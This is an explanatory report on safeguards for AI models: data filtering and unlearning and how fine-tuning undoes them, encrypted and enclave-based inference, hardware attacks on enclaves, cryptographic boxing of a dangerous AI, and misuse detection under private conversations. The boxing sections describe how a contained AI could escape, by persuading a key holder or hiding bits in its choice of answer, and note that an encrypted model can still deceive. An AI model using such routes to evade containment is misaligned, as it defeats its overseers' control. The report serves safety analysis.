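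Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, the program computed the gradient as usual but set it to zero everywhere outside the reserved weights. For some of the other articles, the program switched the reserved weights off so that the model learned to work without them, and it trained the model normally on the rest. Setting the reserved weights to zero at the end removed more biology knowledge than document filtering did, at any given level of general ability. Reaching the same loss on general text took about 5% or 6% more computation than ordinary training.

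The advantage comes from unlabelled text. In another experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, but left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of that amount. Once the reserved weights had begun to handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also mostly changed those weights. This evidence is early because the bilingual models had at most 64 million weights.

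A developer can also keep the removable part for users who need it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized programming language. A vaccine laboratory could use the model with the virology module switched on, while the public version left it out. The results of one training run nearly matched those of five separately filtered models, at a fifth of the training cost. The researchers tested the approach on models with up to 5 billion weights. A developer that publishes the weights has to leave out the restricted modules, since anyone could switch them back on.

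### Distillation after unlearning

If a model is already pretrained, distillation may make unlearning last. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities a "teacher" model gives to each possible next token.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that changing a model's outputs is not enough to remove a capability. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. The bilingual model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student model that started from random weights and trained on the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

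The developer can therefore unlearn the material first, then distil the result into a fresh model. Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and using it as its own student. They replaced its weights θ with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise and α and β set the amount of damage. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. More damage gave more resistance to relearning but made the repair longer. At its strongest, the method matched retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computation, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

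Those figures come from small models and simple subjects, such as Korean and multiplication. On Gemma 2 2B and the WMDP questions, the method again slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score fell by 4.88% and other methods achieved a similar balance. The researchers had repaired that model with only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining used. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one can unlearn first at little extra cost.

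### Why estimates of durability differ

Researchers often measure durability by how much text an attacker needs to bring a model's loss on the removed subject down to that of an ordinary model. The amounts differ by a factor of almost a thousand. The table gives these amounts in millions of tokens for the Wikipedia experiment and for *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), which removed medicine from a model with about 1 billion weights.

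| Method | Shilov and colleagues, biology | Glarou and Jaggi, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 85 to 92 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | | 0.23 |
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 | 0.15, on top of filtering |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 | |
| Filtering plus suppression during pretraining | | 2.09 |

The unfiltered Wikipedia model had seen about 137 million tokens of biology, so the attacker had to supply roughly two-thirds as much as the filter had removed. Glarou and Jaggi trained on educational web pages but fine-tuned and tested on research papers from PubMed. Their unfiltered model had seen little writing of that kind either, so a filtered model could probably catch up partly by learning the style of such papers. The smaller figures are therefore poor estimates of how quickly a model learns medicine, though useful for comparing methods within the study.

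Glarou and Jaggi's own method did best in that comparison. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it takes one step of gradient ascent on medical documents that the filter removed. This raised the number of tokens the attack needed to about 20 times the number for filtering alone, with little effect on general text. The attack still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the model trained on.

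Filtering can also be cheap to undo in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. This reduced performance on viral proteins but mostly not on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing virus families then restored the lost performance, for about $80 in computing time for the largest models.

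O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect getting good data to be harder than running more steps, and note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. This obstacle is smaller where the relevant data is already organized and public.

### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A search tool could supply such a passage automatically. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. They point out that a person who can search for the passage could read it without the model, although a novice might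 still need the model to explain it.

Filtering also does little to prevent harmful behaviour that takes no special knowledge, such as writing insults, because a model can learn the words it needs from harmless text. In two earlier studies, models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because they had seen fewer examples of what they were supposed to avoid. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, therefore judge filtering more promising against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. They add that developers can hardly be sure of finding every harmful document, and that safeguards for open-weight models remain immature overall.

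Removing a subject from the training data also removes its legitimate uses. In the Wikipedia experiment, a stricter filter that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science made the model worse at those subjects. Bengio and colleagues give the example of coding, which is commercially valuable but useful for cyberattacks. Few developers would filter out coding. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unanswered question whether a model can still work out dangerous facts from the remaining data.

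### What developers disclose

Several developers say they filter pretraining data for safety. In a 2025 post, Anthropic described an experiment that used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI says that for GPT-5 it reduced personal information in the training data and used classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from November, describes similar steps for a newer model and says that future filters will target individual harms.

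Outsiders can rarely judge how well these filters work. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no frontier developer had explained precisely what it removed, how, or with what effect. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reported that model documentation still often omitted how much data a developer filtered. This matters because, according to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. Maiwald and colleagues note, for instance, that the developers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes.

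### Duplicates and personal details

Developers also clean the same data for privacy, which is easier. The Beam developers removed duplicate and near-duplicate passages to reduce memorization. Deduplication requires no judgement about what is private. If a phone number appears on 500 copies of a page, deleting 499 of them makes the model much less likely to memorize the number, even if nobody noticed it. Deduplication does little to keep out hazardous knowledge, because fifty explanations of a procedure in different words are not duplicates.

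The Beam developers also scrubbed sensitive personal details. A scrubbing program deletes or replaces items such as phone numbers and email addresses and leaves the rest of the document in place, much like token filtering. Since a model cannot guess a phone number, removing every copy from the training data keeps the number out of the model.

A phone number that the scrubber misses exposes only one person. Hazardous documents that a filter misses can add up, because each may cover part of the same subject. Scrubbing is still less dependable than differential privacy, because a program that fails to recognize one way of writing a phone number will miss every number written that way.

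## Running models on data the operator cannot see

Filtering and scrubbing protect people whose details appear in the training data, but not someone who types their symptoms into a chatbot, because the company's server still receives the question in readable form. Homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation can hide the question from the company, but they make a language model thousands of times slower. Secure enclaves usually slow it by less than a quarter, but they depend on hardware that researchers have broken into.

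### Calculating on encrypted numbers

Gentry's *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* describes a worker who does a calculation without the secret key and returns a result that only the key's owner can decrypt.

A toy scheme shows how this is possible. Suppose the user's secret key is 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the user adds a small random multiple of 10, called the noise, and a large random multiple of the key. The digit 3 might become 3 + 20 + 57 × 1,001 = 57,080, and the digit 2 might become 2 + 10 + 34 × 1,001 = 34,046. To decrypt a number, the user divides it by 1,001 and reads the last digit of the remainder. Dividing 57,080 by 1,001 leaves 23, so the digit was 3.

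The server receives only 57,080 and 34,046. If it adds them, it gets 91,126, which leaves a remainder of 35 when the user divides by the key. The last digit is 5, or 3 + 2. If the server multiplies them instead, it gets 1,943,345,680. This leaves 276, and the last digit is 6, or 3 × 2. The server has done the arithmetic correctly without learning either digit. (Anyone could break a scheme with numbers this small. Real schemes use far larger numbers and harder mathematics.)

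The noise grows with every operation. The remainders 23 and 12 became 35 after the addition but 276 after the multiplication. If the server multiplies the product by the encrypted 3 once more, the remainder should be 276 × 23 = 6,348. That is larger than the key, 1,001, so dividing by the key leaves 342. The user reads its last digit, 2, but the correct product is 18, which ends in 8.

The server therefore has to reduce the noise before it gets too large, using a procedure called bootstrapping. The user supplies an encrypted copy of the secret key, and the server uses it to run the decryption procedure on the noisy number while everything stays encrypted. Decryption removes the old noise, so only the noise from the procedure itself remains. Bootstrapping takes a lot of computation. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 13 multiplications in a row before bootstrapping again,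 and bootstrapping still takes 1.78 of the 3.02 seconds needed for each layer of the model.

### Why language models are slow under encryption

A language model mostly multiplies numbers by weights and adds the results, which suits homomorphic encryption well. Encrypted language model systems mostly use CKKS, a scheme that works on approximate decimal numbers and packs many of them into one encrypted block. Yu and colleagues fit 32,768 numbers into each block, so one operation acts on all of them.

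The steps between those multiplications are harder to compute because CKKS offers only addition and multiplication. A model uses exponentials and division to calculate the attention weights between tokens, and square roots to keep its activations at a steady size. Developers replace each of these functions with a polynomial that approximates it over a limited range of inputs.

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* that the calculation takes longer when a polynomial must cover a wider range or meet a stricter accuracy target, because both require a higher degree. Each multiplication can at most double the degree, so a polynomial of degree 64 needs at least six multiplications in a row. A few unusually large activations can therefore slow down the whole calculation, because they widen the range the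 polynomial has to cover. Fan and colleagues reduce these outliers by rotating the model's internal coordinates, which spreads a large value over many smaller ones.

Ordinary software can check a number's size and use a quicker formula if it is small. The server can't do this because it can't see the number. Kun (2024) points out that an encrypted program must take as many steps as its worst case, since finishing early would reveal that the input was easy.

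Yu and colleagues estimate that Llama 3 8B, running under encryption, takes 1.61 minutes to produce one token on an Nvidia A100 graphics card. A 200-token answer would take more than five hours. Without encryption, the same card takes very roughly a hundredth of a second per token, so encryption makes the model about 10,000 times slower. The true time may be longer, because the researchers timed the parts of the model separately and added up the results. A continuous run would also have to keep moving weights on and off the card, which holds 80 gigabytes, while the weights prepared for encrypted computation fill hundreds.

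Fan and colleagues ran all 32 layers in sequence. Their system took 366.4 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one H100, a newer card, while an earlier design took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. The paper doesn't report the accuracy of the fully encrypted run, though three repetitions of one test all produced the expected next token. For longer contexts, *ROSETTA* (2026) reports between 1.3 and 6.8 minutes per token on a graphics card, 1.4 to 2 times faster than Cachemir's method. Bootstrapping doesn't always take the most time. In *MOAI* (2026), the large matrix multiplications in one part of each layer took about 18 seconds, while three bootstrapping steps took about 3.4.

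Text generation is harder still, because the model needs each chosen token before it can calculate the next. In most systems, the user's device has to decrypt the result, pick the token, encrypt it and send it back every time. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a method that keeps the whole process on the server, so the user can send a prompt and disconnect. On an H100, the smallest version of GPT-2 takes 77 minutes to process the prompt and then 544 seconds to generate each token.

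### Splitting numbers between computers

Secure multiparty computation divides each secret among several computers instead of encrypting it under one key. Suppose a user wants to hide the number 42 from two servers, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The user picks a random number, say 77, for server A and gives server B 65, since 77 + 65 = 142, which wraps around to 42. Each server holds a random number that reveals nothing on its own. The user splits a second number, 30, into 58 for A and 72 for B.

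| | Server A | Server B | Total after wrapping around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 42 | 77 | 65 | 42 |
| Shares of 30 | 58 | 72 | 30 |
| Each server adds its own shares | 35 | 37 | 72 |

The servers have added 42 and 30 without communicating or learning either number. They can multiply a secret by a known weight in the same way, since doubling both shares doubles the total.

To multiply two secrets together, the servers have to exchange messages. One method gives them shares of two random numbers and of their product in advance, such as 4, 11 and 44. To multiply the secrets 6 and 7, they work out and reveal the differences 6 − 4 = 2 and 7 − 11 = −4. Neither server knows the 4 or the 11, so the differences reveal nothing about the secrets. The product is

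44 + (2 × 11) + (−4 × 4) + (2 × −4) = 42,

and each server can calculate its own share of that sum. They need fresh random numbers for every multiplication.

Nonlinear functions are again the slow part. A single share does not reveal whether the secret is positive or negative, so even checking its sign requires a special protocol. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes a mixed design that uses shares for the matrix multiplications and garbled circuits for the rest. Garbled circuits are a heavier technique that encrypts a calculation one logic gate at a time.

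*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) collects running times and data transfer figures from earlier papers. One system generated a token with the 7-billion-weight LLaMA in about five minutes, and another, BumbleBee, took about eight minutes on ordinary processors. Two others sent roughly 60 and 285 gigabytes between the computers. At one gigabit per second, 60 gigabytes takes eight minutes to transfer, so a faster processor would not help much.

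Newer designs reduce this overhead but don't eliminate it. *SecMoE* (2026) sends 1.8 to 29.8 times less data than two earlier systems when it runs mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. *FuseFSS* (2026) uses two servers, each with a recent graphics card, and prepares special keys before the query arrives. This shortens the user's wait, but the servers need new keys for every run.

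Multiparty computation protects the user only if the servers don't combine their shares of the data. If one company runs both servers, its staff can easily put the shares together and read the data. Some protocols avoid this problem by making the user's own device one of the parties, but the device must then stay connected and do much of the computation.

### Sealing off part of a computer

Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to a model on a rented server. If the model runs inside a secure enclave, it can work on the records in readable form.

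The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the server's operating system and the cloud company's administrators see only encrypted data. Language models also need graphics cards, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how recent Nvidia cards extend this protection to their own memory and to the links between chips.

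When the enclave starts, the hardware measures the software by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the program changes. For attestation, the hardware signs this measurement with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The hospital checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of a program it has inspected or trusts someone else to have inspected. If they match, the hospital sends the enclave the key to the patient records, encrypted so that only this enclave can read the key. The model's developer can release the key to the weights in the same way.

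Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it is well written. If the approved program saves every question to an unprotected disk, the attestation will still be valid even though the questions are exposed.

Asad and Grunseid compared the same workloads on the same Nvidia B200 cards with and without this protection. It reduced speed by about 1.5% for a model with 229 billion weights on four cards and by about 3% on eight. Training on eight cards was 10% to 13% slower. The arithmetic ran at full speed, and the extra time came from encrypting traffic between chips. Each command to the graphics card took about 12 microseconds longer, so software that issued hundreds of small commands per token was much slower than software that bundled them. With standard settings, the loss of speed could reach 30% to 40%.

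Asad and Grunseid both work for a company called Confidential.ai, and their low figures depend on careful configuration. Nvidia, which sells the chips, reports a similar result. Other measurements vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found losses of 4% to 8% on the older H100, and under 10% when Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion weights ran on ordinary processors. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found losses of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models. Software settings probably explain part of the difference. Asad and Grunseid first measured a loss of 16% on one workload, then 2% after a clean restart.

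Even the worst of these figures is tiny compared with the cost of the cryptographic methods.

| Method | Model | Hardware | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama 3 8B | One A100 | 97 seconds per token |
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama 3 8B | One H100 | 366 seconds for a 128-token prompt |
| Homomorphic encryption, with the user offline | GPT-2 small | One H100 | 544 seconds per token |
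| Multiparty computation | LLaMA 7B | Ordinary processors | About 8 minutes per token |
| Secure enclave | Mistral 7B | One H100 | 17.7% fewer tokens per second |
| Secure enclave | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B) | Four B200s | About 1.5% fewer tokens per second |

### Services for the public

Large companies have therefore chosen hardware isolation for private AI services. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone to handle. The servers use Apple's own chips, and Apple publishes their software in a public log so outside researchers can inspect it. An iPhone encrypts its request so that only servers running logged software can read it. According to Apple, the server keeps nothing after it replies, and even administrators cannot see the data it processes.

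Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 so that WhatsApp could offer features such as summaries of unread messages, which Meta cannot read. It combines enclaves on AMD processors with Nvidia GPUs, and another company relays the requests so that Meta doesn't see users' internet addresses. Google followed in November 2025 with Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on its own AI chips inside a similar protected environment.

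Users of these services still have to trust several things they can't check. The chip's manufacturer must have designed it properly and kept its signing keys safe. Someone competent must have read the published software, and it must have no serious flaws. The app on the user's phone must perform the checks, and in Apple's case the same company makes the phone, the server chip and the software on both. This is still better than a written promise not to look, because a company that wanted to read everyone's questions would have to publish software that allowed it, hide a flaw well enough to fool outside experts, or tamper with the hardware.

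### Attacks on the hardware

Two teams published three attacks on such hardware in the autumn of 2025. Each attack used an interposer, a small device that someone with access to the server fits between the processor and its memory.

KU Leuven says the researchers behind its Battering RAM attack built their device for less than 50 euros and used it to extract sensitive information from protected cloud servers. Battering RAM and a similar attack called WireTap worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, which extended their WireTap attack to DDR5, the type in current servers. The parts for the DDR5 attack device cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek.

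TEE.fail exploits the processors' memory encryption, which always turns the same data in the same place into the same encrypted result. An attacker who watches long enough can learn which result stands for which data. The researchers used this to recover the secret attestation keys of Intel and AMD machines. Nvidia's protection for graphics cards relies on those machines, so the attack undermined it too.

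A stolen attestation key does more damage than a single server that leaks data, because the thief can use the key to sign a false statement that an ordinary computer is a genuine enclave. A hospital that checks the signature will find it valid and send its records to a machine that the thief can read.

Intel acknowledges the research in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) but says it still does not undertake to prevent physical attacks of this type. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. Their position is consistent, since they never promised protection against someone who can attach devices to the memory. But a data centre's operator can do that, and customers often buy enclaves to avoid having to trust the operator.

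Enclaves still protect against hackers who break in over the internet and against employees who have passwords but no physical access to the machines. They offer much less protection against a cloud company determined to cheat or a government that can enter the building. Guards, cameras and locked server cabinets reduce the risk, but a remote user has to trust that these are in place.

### What hiding the question leaves unchanged

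A model gives essentially the same answer when the operator cannot see the question. Enclaves run the ordinary program, and homomorphic encryption reproduces its results with small errors. Yu and colleagues tested the effect of those errors by running Llama 3 8B with its nonlinear steps replaced by the approximations used in homomorphic encryption. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 8.83, and its accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing went from 71.32% to 71.57%.

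A model gives the same dangerous answers under encryption as it does without it. If it would explain how to make a toxin, the user will be able to decrypt the complete explanation. If it has learned to refuse, it will still refuse, unless a jailbreak defeats the refusal. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) proposes a homomorphic filter for jailbreaks because they still work under encryption. Encryption matters for safety only because the company can no longer read the conversation, which makes misuse harder to detect.

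### Protecting the weights

Private inference can also protect a model's weights from theft, depending on whether the system hides the weights or only the user's data. In the homomorphic systems of Yu and Fan, only the user's data is encrypted. The server works with readable weights, so anyone who broke into it could copy the model.

An enclave can protect both the model's weights and the user's question. The developer encrypts the weights and releases the key only to an enclave running an approved program. A thief who copied the encrypted file could not use it. If the approved program includes filters that block harmful requests, the staff of a rented data centre could not run the model without them. The slowdown of a few per cent is minor for a company that already buys large numbers of chips.

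Customers can still train an imitation from the model's answers. A flaw in the approved program, or an employee with the authority to approve a new one, could expose the weights. The physical attacks matter more for model weights than for most private conversations. Few people would open up a server to read one person's medical questions, but a state that wanted a leading model could easily afford a $1,000 device and someone to install it.

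Multiparty computation can also protect a model if two companies each hold a random share of every weight, because a thief then has to steal both sets of shares. Dahl (2017), in *Private Image Analysis with MPC*, notes that training can run this way too, so that nobody sees the learned parameters. Each token takes minutes, so companies are unlikely to run a commercial chatbot this way, but it might suit a small, valuable model that answers few questions.

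### Keeping a dangerous model encrypted

Some people have proposed using encryption to protect the world from a model, as well as to protect the model from the world. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, imagines an AI that can improve itself and might destroy humanity if it had any influence on the outside world. Cutting off its internet connection might not be enough, since every computer gives off heat and radio waves that a very capable AI might use to send signals.

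In Christiano's scheme, the researchers encrypt Hal's program and run it homomorphically, far from the secret key. They ask Hal to design a second AI that is provably friendly to people. Hal's answer is also encrypted. The researchers delete Hal, test the design automatically under encryption, and then decrypt a single bit showing whether it passed. If it did, they run the new AI under encryption and decrypt only its output. Otherwise, they decrypt nothing else.

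The argument for the box is that Hal could not detectably affect the world during its run without breaking the encryption. Secure encryption makes it impossible in practice to distinguish an encrypted run of Hal from an encrypted run of a harmless program of the same length. If Hal had a detectable effect, someone could use it to tell the two apart.

Andrew Trask, who writes as iamtrask (2017), presented a simpler version with working code. Trask encrypted the weights of a small neural network and trained it on unencrypted data. A thief who copied the network could not use it, and its predictions were meaningless until a human with the secret key decrypted them. Trask suggested that a person could control a superintelligence this way, by unlocking either the whole AI or individual predictions. The demonstration covered only a logic puzzle and sorting film reviews into positive and negative,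 and Trask chose an encryption method that was easy to explain but possibly less secure.

An encrypted model performs the same calculation as it would unencrypted, so it learns just as much from its training data. Trask's argument that the outside world would look encrypted to such an AI is therefore misleading. Encryption limits who can read the model's output, but the model can still plan or deceive in its answers.

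### What happens when someone decrypts an answer

The protection ends for any output that someone decrypts. Christiano's one-bit verdict gives Hal almost no room to influence anyone. But a 200-token answer, with Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, can carry about 3,400 bits, which is enough for a persuasive argument or a piece of malicious code, and an AI assistant has to produce many such answers every day. Commenters on *Building Safe A.I*, a forum discussion of Trask's post, objected that a superintelligence might convince the key holder to let it out.

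Christiano limits this danger by decrypting only answers that pass an automatic check. This works best for problems with one correct solution that a computer can verify. If a problem has 1,024 valid solutions, the AI can send up to 10 bits of information by choosing which one to give. No such check exists for most questions people want to ask, such as how to treat a disease or run an economy.

The box therefore depends on a reliable test for friendliness, and nobody has one. An early commenter thought researchers were very unlikely to learn to verify an AI built by a hostile superintelligence before they learned to build a safe one directly. One reply was that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it, so Hal could supply the proof along with the design. But the researchers would first have to define "friendly" in a formal language, which may be as hard as the original problem.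 Christiano agreed that the test, rather than the encryption, was the weak point.

Encryption also hinders other safety work. Researchers may read a model's reasoning or examine its activations to learn what it is planning, but they can't do either while the model is encrypted. Even in Trask's demonstration, the developer has to decrypt the loss to see whether training is going well. Decrypting more helps researchers understand the model but also gives it more chances to influence them.

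### Who holds the key

A company that spends billions on a model will want to sell its answers. If it also holds the decryption key, it has a strong incentive to decrypt them, so the encryption protects the model from thieves but doesn't stop the company from using it. Giving the key to a government or a single regulator would concentrate power in that body. The forum post *FHE Can't Save Us* argues that whoever controlled the key to a superintelligence would have a dangerous amount of power, perhaps as dangerous as the AI itself.

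The key can instead be split so that several custodians have to cooperate. Suppose five institutions each hold a share and any three can decrypt. No single custodian could then release the model or block its use. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* adds that the custodians could stop a misbehaving AI by destroying shares. Once three had done so, the other two could never read its output again. The switch works only while the model remains encrypted, because destroying the key does not affect a copy that someone has already decrypted. Three custodians could also agree to misuse their shares.

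The box would fail if anyone, including the AI, found a way to break the encryption. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* reports that SIKE, a scheme that had passed early rounds of US government testing, was broken in 2022 in an hour on an ordinary PC. AI is now finding new attacks. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* describes two by Claude Mythos, on a signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither breaks homomorphic encryption, but a box for a superintelligence would have to withstand an AI better at breaking codes than the box's designers. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* aims for a scheme that doesn't rely on the assumption that no one will find such an attack, but the plan calls for a quantum computer.

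### What containment would cost

A calculation that normally takes an hour would take more than a year at the slowdown implied by Yu and colleagues' figures. *FHE Can't Save Us* estimates that homomorphic encryption multiplies the computing resources needed by between 1,000 and 1,000,000, and that splitting the work among several parties would add another factor of about 100. Even if better chips and algorithms reduced the combined overhead to a factor of 10, a developer would need ten times as much computing power to train the same model, while its competitors trained theirs without encryption.

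The post overstates one part of the problem. In its formula, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of consecutive steps, which would rule out any long calculation. With bootstrapping, the server can refresh the encrypted numbers as often as necessary, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Running Llama's 32 layers under encryption depended on this. The slowdown is still far too large for training a leading model.

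The researcher who made the 2010 proposal came to doubt it too. In a comment on *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption*, he says he was amused by the idea of encryption that protects people from the data, and wrote the proposal before he was seriously involved in AI safety. He now thinks even a tenfold slowdown would probably be unacceptable. He also expects AI systems to cause trouble through wide use, including inside the companies that build them, well before anyone could gain much from an AI confined to such limited answers.

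Another commenter suggests containing a model with existing equipment. Researchers could send data to an isolated computer through a one-way link, keep the computer in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and reset it completely after each test. This setup lacks the mathematical guarantee of Christiano's box, but the model would run at full speed and the researchers could examine its activations.

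## Detecting misuse when conversations are private

Enclaves and encryption can keep an AI company from reading its users' conversations. A zero-retention agreement is weaker because the company's computers still process each conversation in readable form, though they store nothing afterwards. These arrangements protect the privacy of people who ask about an illness or a lawsuit, but they also make it harder to detect someone seeking help with a cyberattack.

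### How companies find misuse

A company with full access to conversations can check each one several times. Anthropic (2026) describes a plan from October 2024 in which a fast classifier scores questions and answers in real time and can block them. Later, a model that is cheap to run scans the conversations and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model, and people decide the difficult cases. OpenAI (2025) likewise combines automated systems with human review. Automated checks and human investigations led Anthropic to ban 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Under zero retention, the company keeps no conversations to scan later, so only the real-time check is possible.

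Some misuse looks harmless when each conversation is viewed separately. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze of OpenAI gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Misuse can also be spread across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in over 16 million exchanges and training their own models on them. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer might also produce.

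Stolen credentials cause a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals stole API keys during their break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Every request carried a valid key, so an obvious clue would be a change in what that customer was asking for, which a company can notice only if it has some record of the customer's earlier requests.

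### Checks that report to nobody

The most private check is a classifier that runs inside the enclave with the model. It reads the question and the answer, blocks the answer if it looks dangerous, and reports nothing outside the enclave. Attestation lets users confirm that the enclave is running this program and no other. A similar check is possible in principle under homomorphic encryption. The server calculates an encrypted verdict *b*, which is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and multiplies the encrypted answer by 1 − *b*. If the answer is judged harmful, the user decrypts only zeros, and the server never learns which users had answers blocked.

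A silent classifier can stop any single exchange it recognizes as harmful, but the company does not find out that it stopped anything. The company therefore can't ban the user, warn a likely victim or notice that the classifier has begun to fail. The enclave could keep an encrypted history for each user, so that the classifier could connect one person's conversations over several weeks. Connecting different accounts would require a shared store of everyone's conversations, which attackers would want to steal.

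*Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali's talk about OpenAI's work in this area, argues that attested hardware can support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Updates are difficult because every change to the classifier changes the program's fingerprint, so someone has to inspect and approve the new version. Developers revise their classifiers often because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

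The user's own device could also run the check before encrypting the question. The device already holds the readable text and perhaps a long history of conversations, so the user reveals nothing new to anyone. But the device's owner controls what it runs, so the check is more useful against careless or impulsive misuse than against a determined attacker, unless an employer manages the device. A phone can also run only a small classifier, and it has no access to activity on other devices. If the check reported its findings, people might find it more intrusive than a check on a server, because the reports would come from their own phones.

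### What a flag is worth when nobody can read the text

A check can instead send the company a short warning without the conversation. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed such a system, called Private Safety Processing, in August. An automated program looks for patterns across a business customer's conversations, which stay in storage the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. If the program finds a problem, OpenAI learns its category and severity, and the customer receives the full alert.

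This arrangement works well when the culprit is a rogue employee or someone with a stolen key, because an honest customer will want to investigate. If the customer is the culprit, OpenAI has only the label as evidence.

When harmful conversations are rare, most of the conversations that even a very good detector flags are harmless. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million conversations, 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 99 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones. A flagged conversation therefore has only about a 1% chance of being harmful.

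The false flags are manageable if reviewers can read the flagged text. At two minutes per flag, they could review all 10,100 in about 340 hours and discard the false ones. If nobody may read the text, the company can punish about 100 innocent users for every guilty one, do nothing, or ask flagged customers to explain themselves. OpenAI lets customers share the relevant text when they appeal, but an innocent customer then has to give up some privacy to show it did nothing wrong.

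A second detector would help greatly if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would confirm 98 of the 99 true flags and only about 10 of the 10,000 false ones. In practice, different detectors tend to err on the same subjects. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's classifiers had wrongly flagged whole groups of harmless conversations, including advice on CVs, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* creatures. A second classifier might well flag the same conversations.

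The company could also count the flags on each account, which doesn't require reading any text. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 100,000 people with 100 each, and all the harmful ones come from ten people with ten each. If the company acts only on accounts with at least three flags, it will almost certainly catch all ten, along with about 15 innocent people. About 40% of the accounts it acts on are guilty, whereas only 1% of individual flags are correct. But this assumes that false flags are spread randomly across users, and someone who often plays *Dungeons & Dragons* could soon get three. The rule also misses anyone who has had a single harmful conversation, however serious.

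### Summaries of many conversations

Tamkin and colleagues built Clio so that Anthropic could learn how people use Claude without staff reading conversations. A language model first summarizes each conversation and is instructed to leave out private details. The program then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes any that still contain private information. An analyst might learn that many people ask Claude to run role-playing games without learning who those people are.

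In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues checked its output on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

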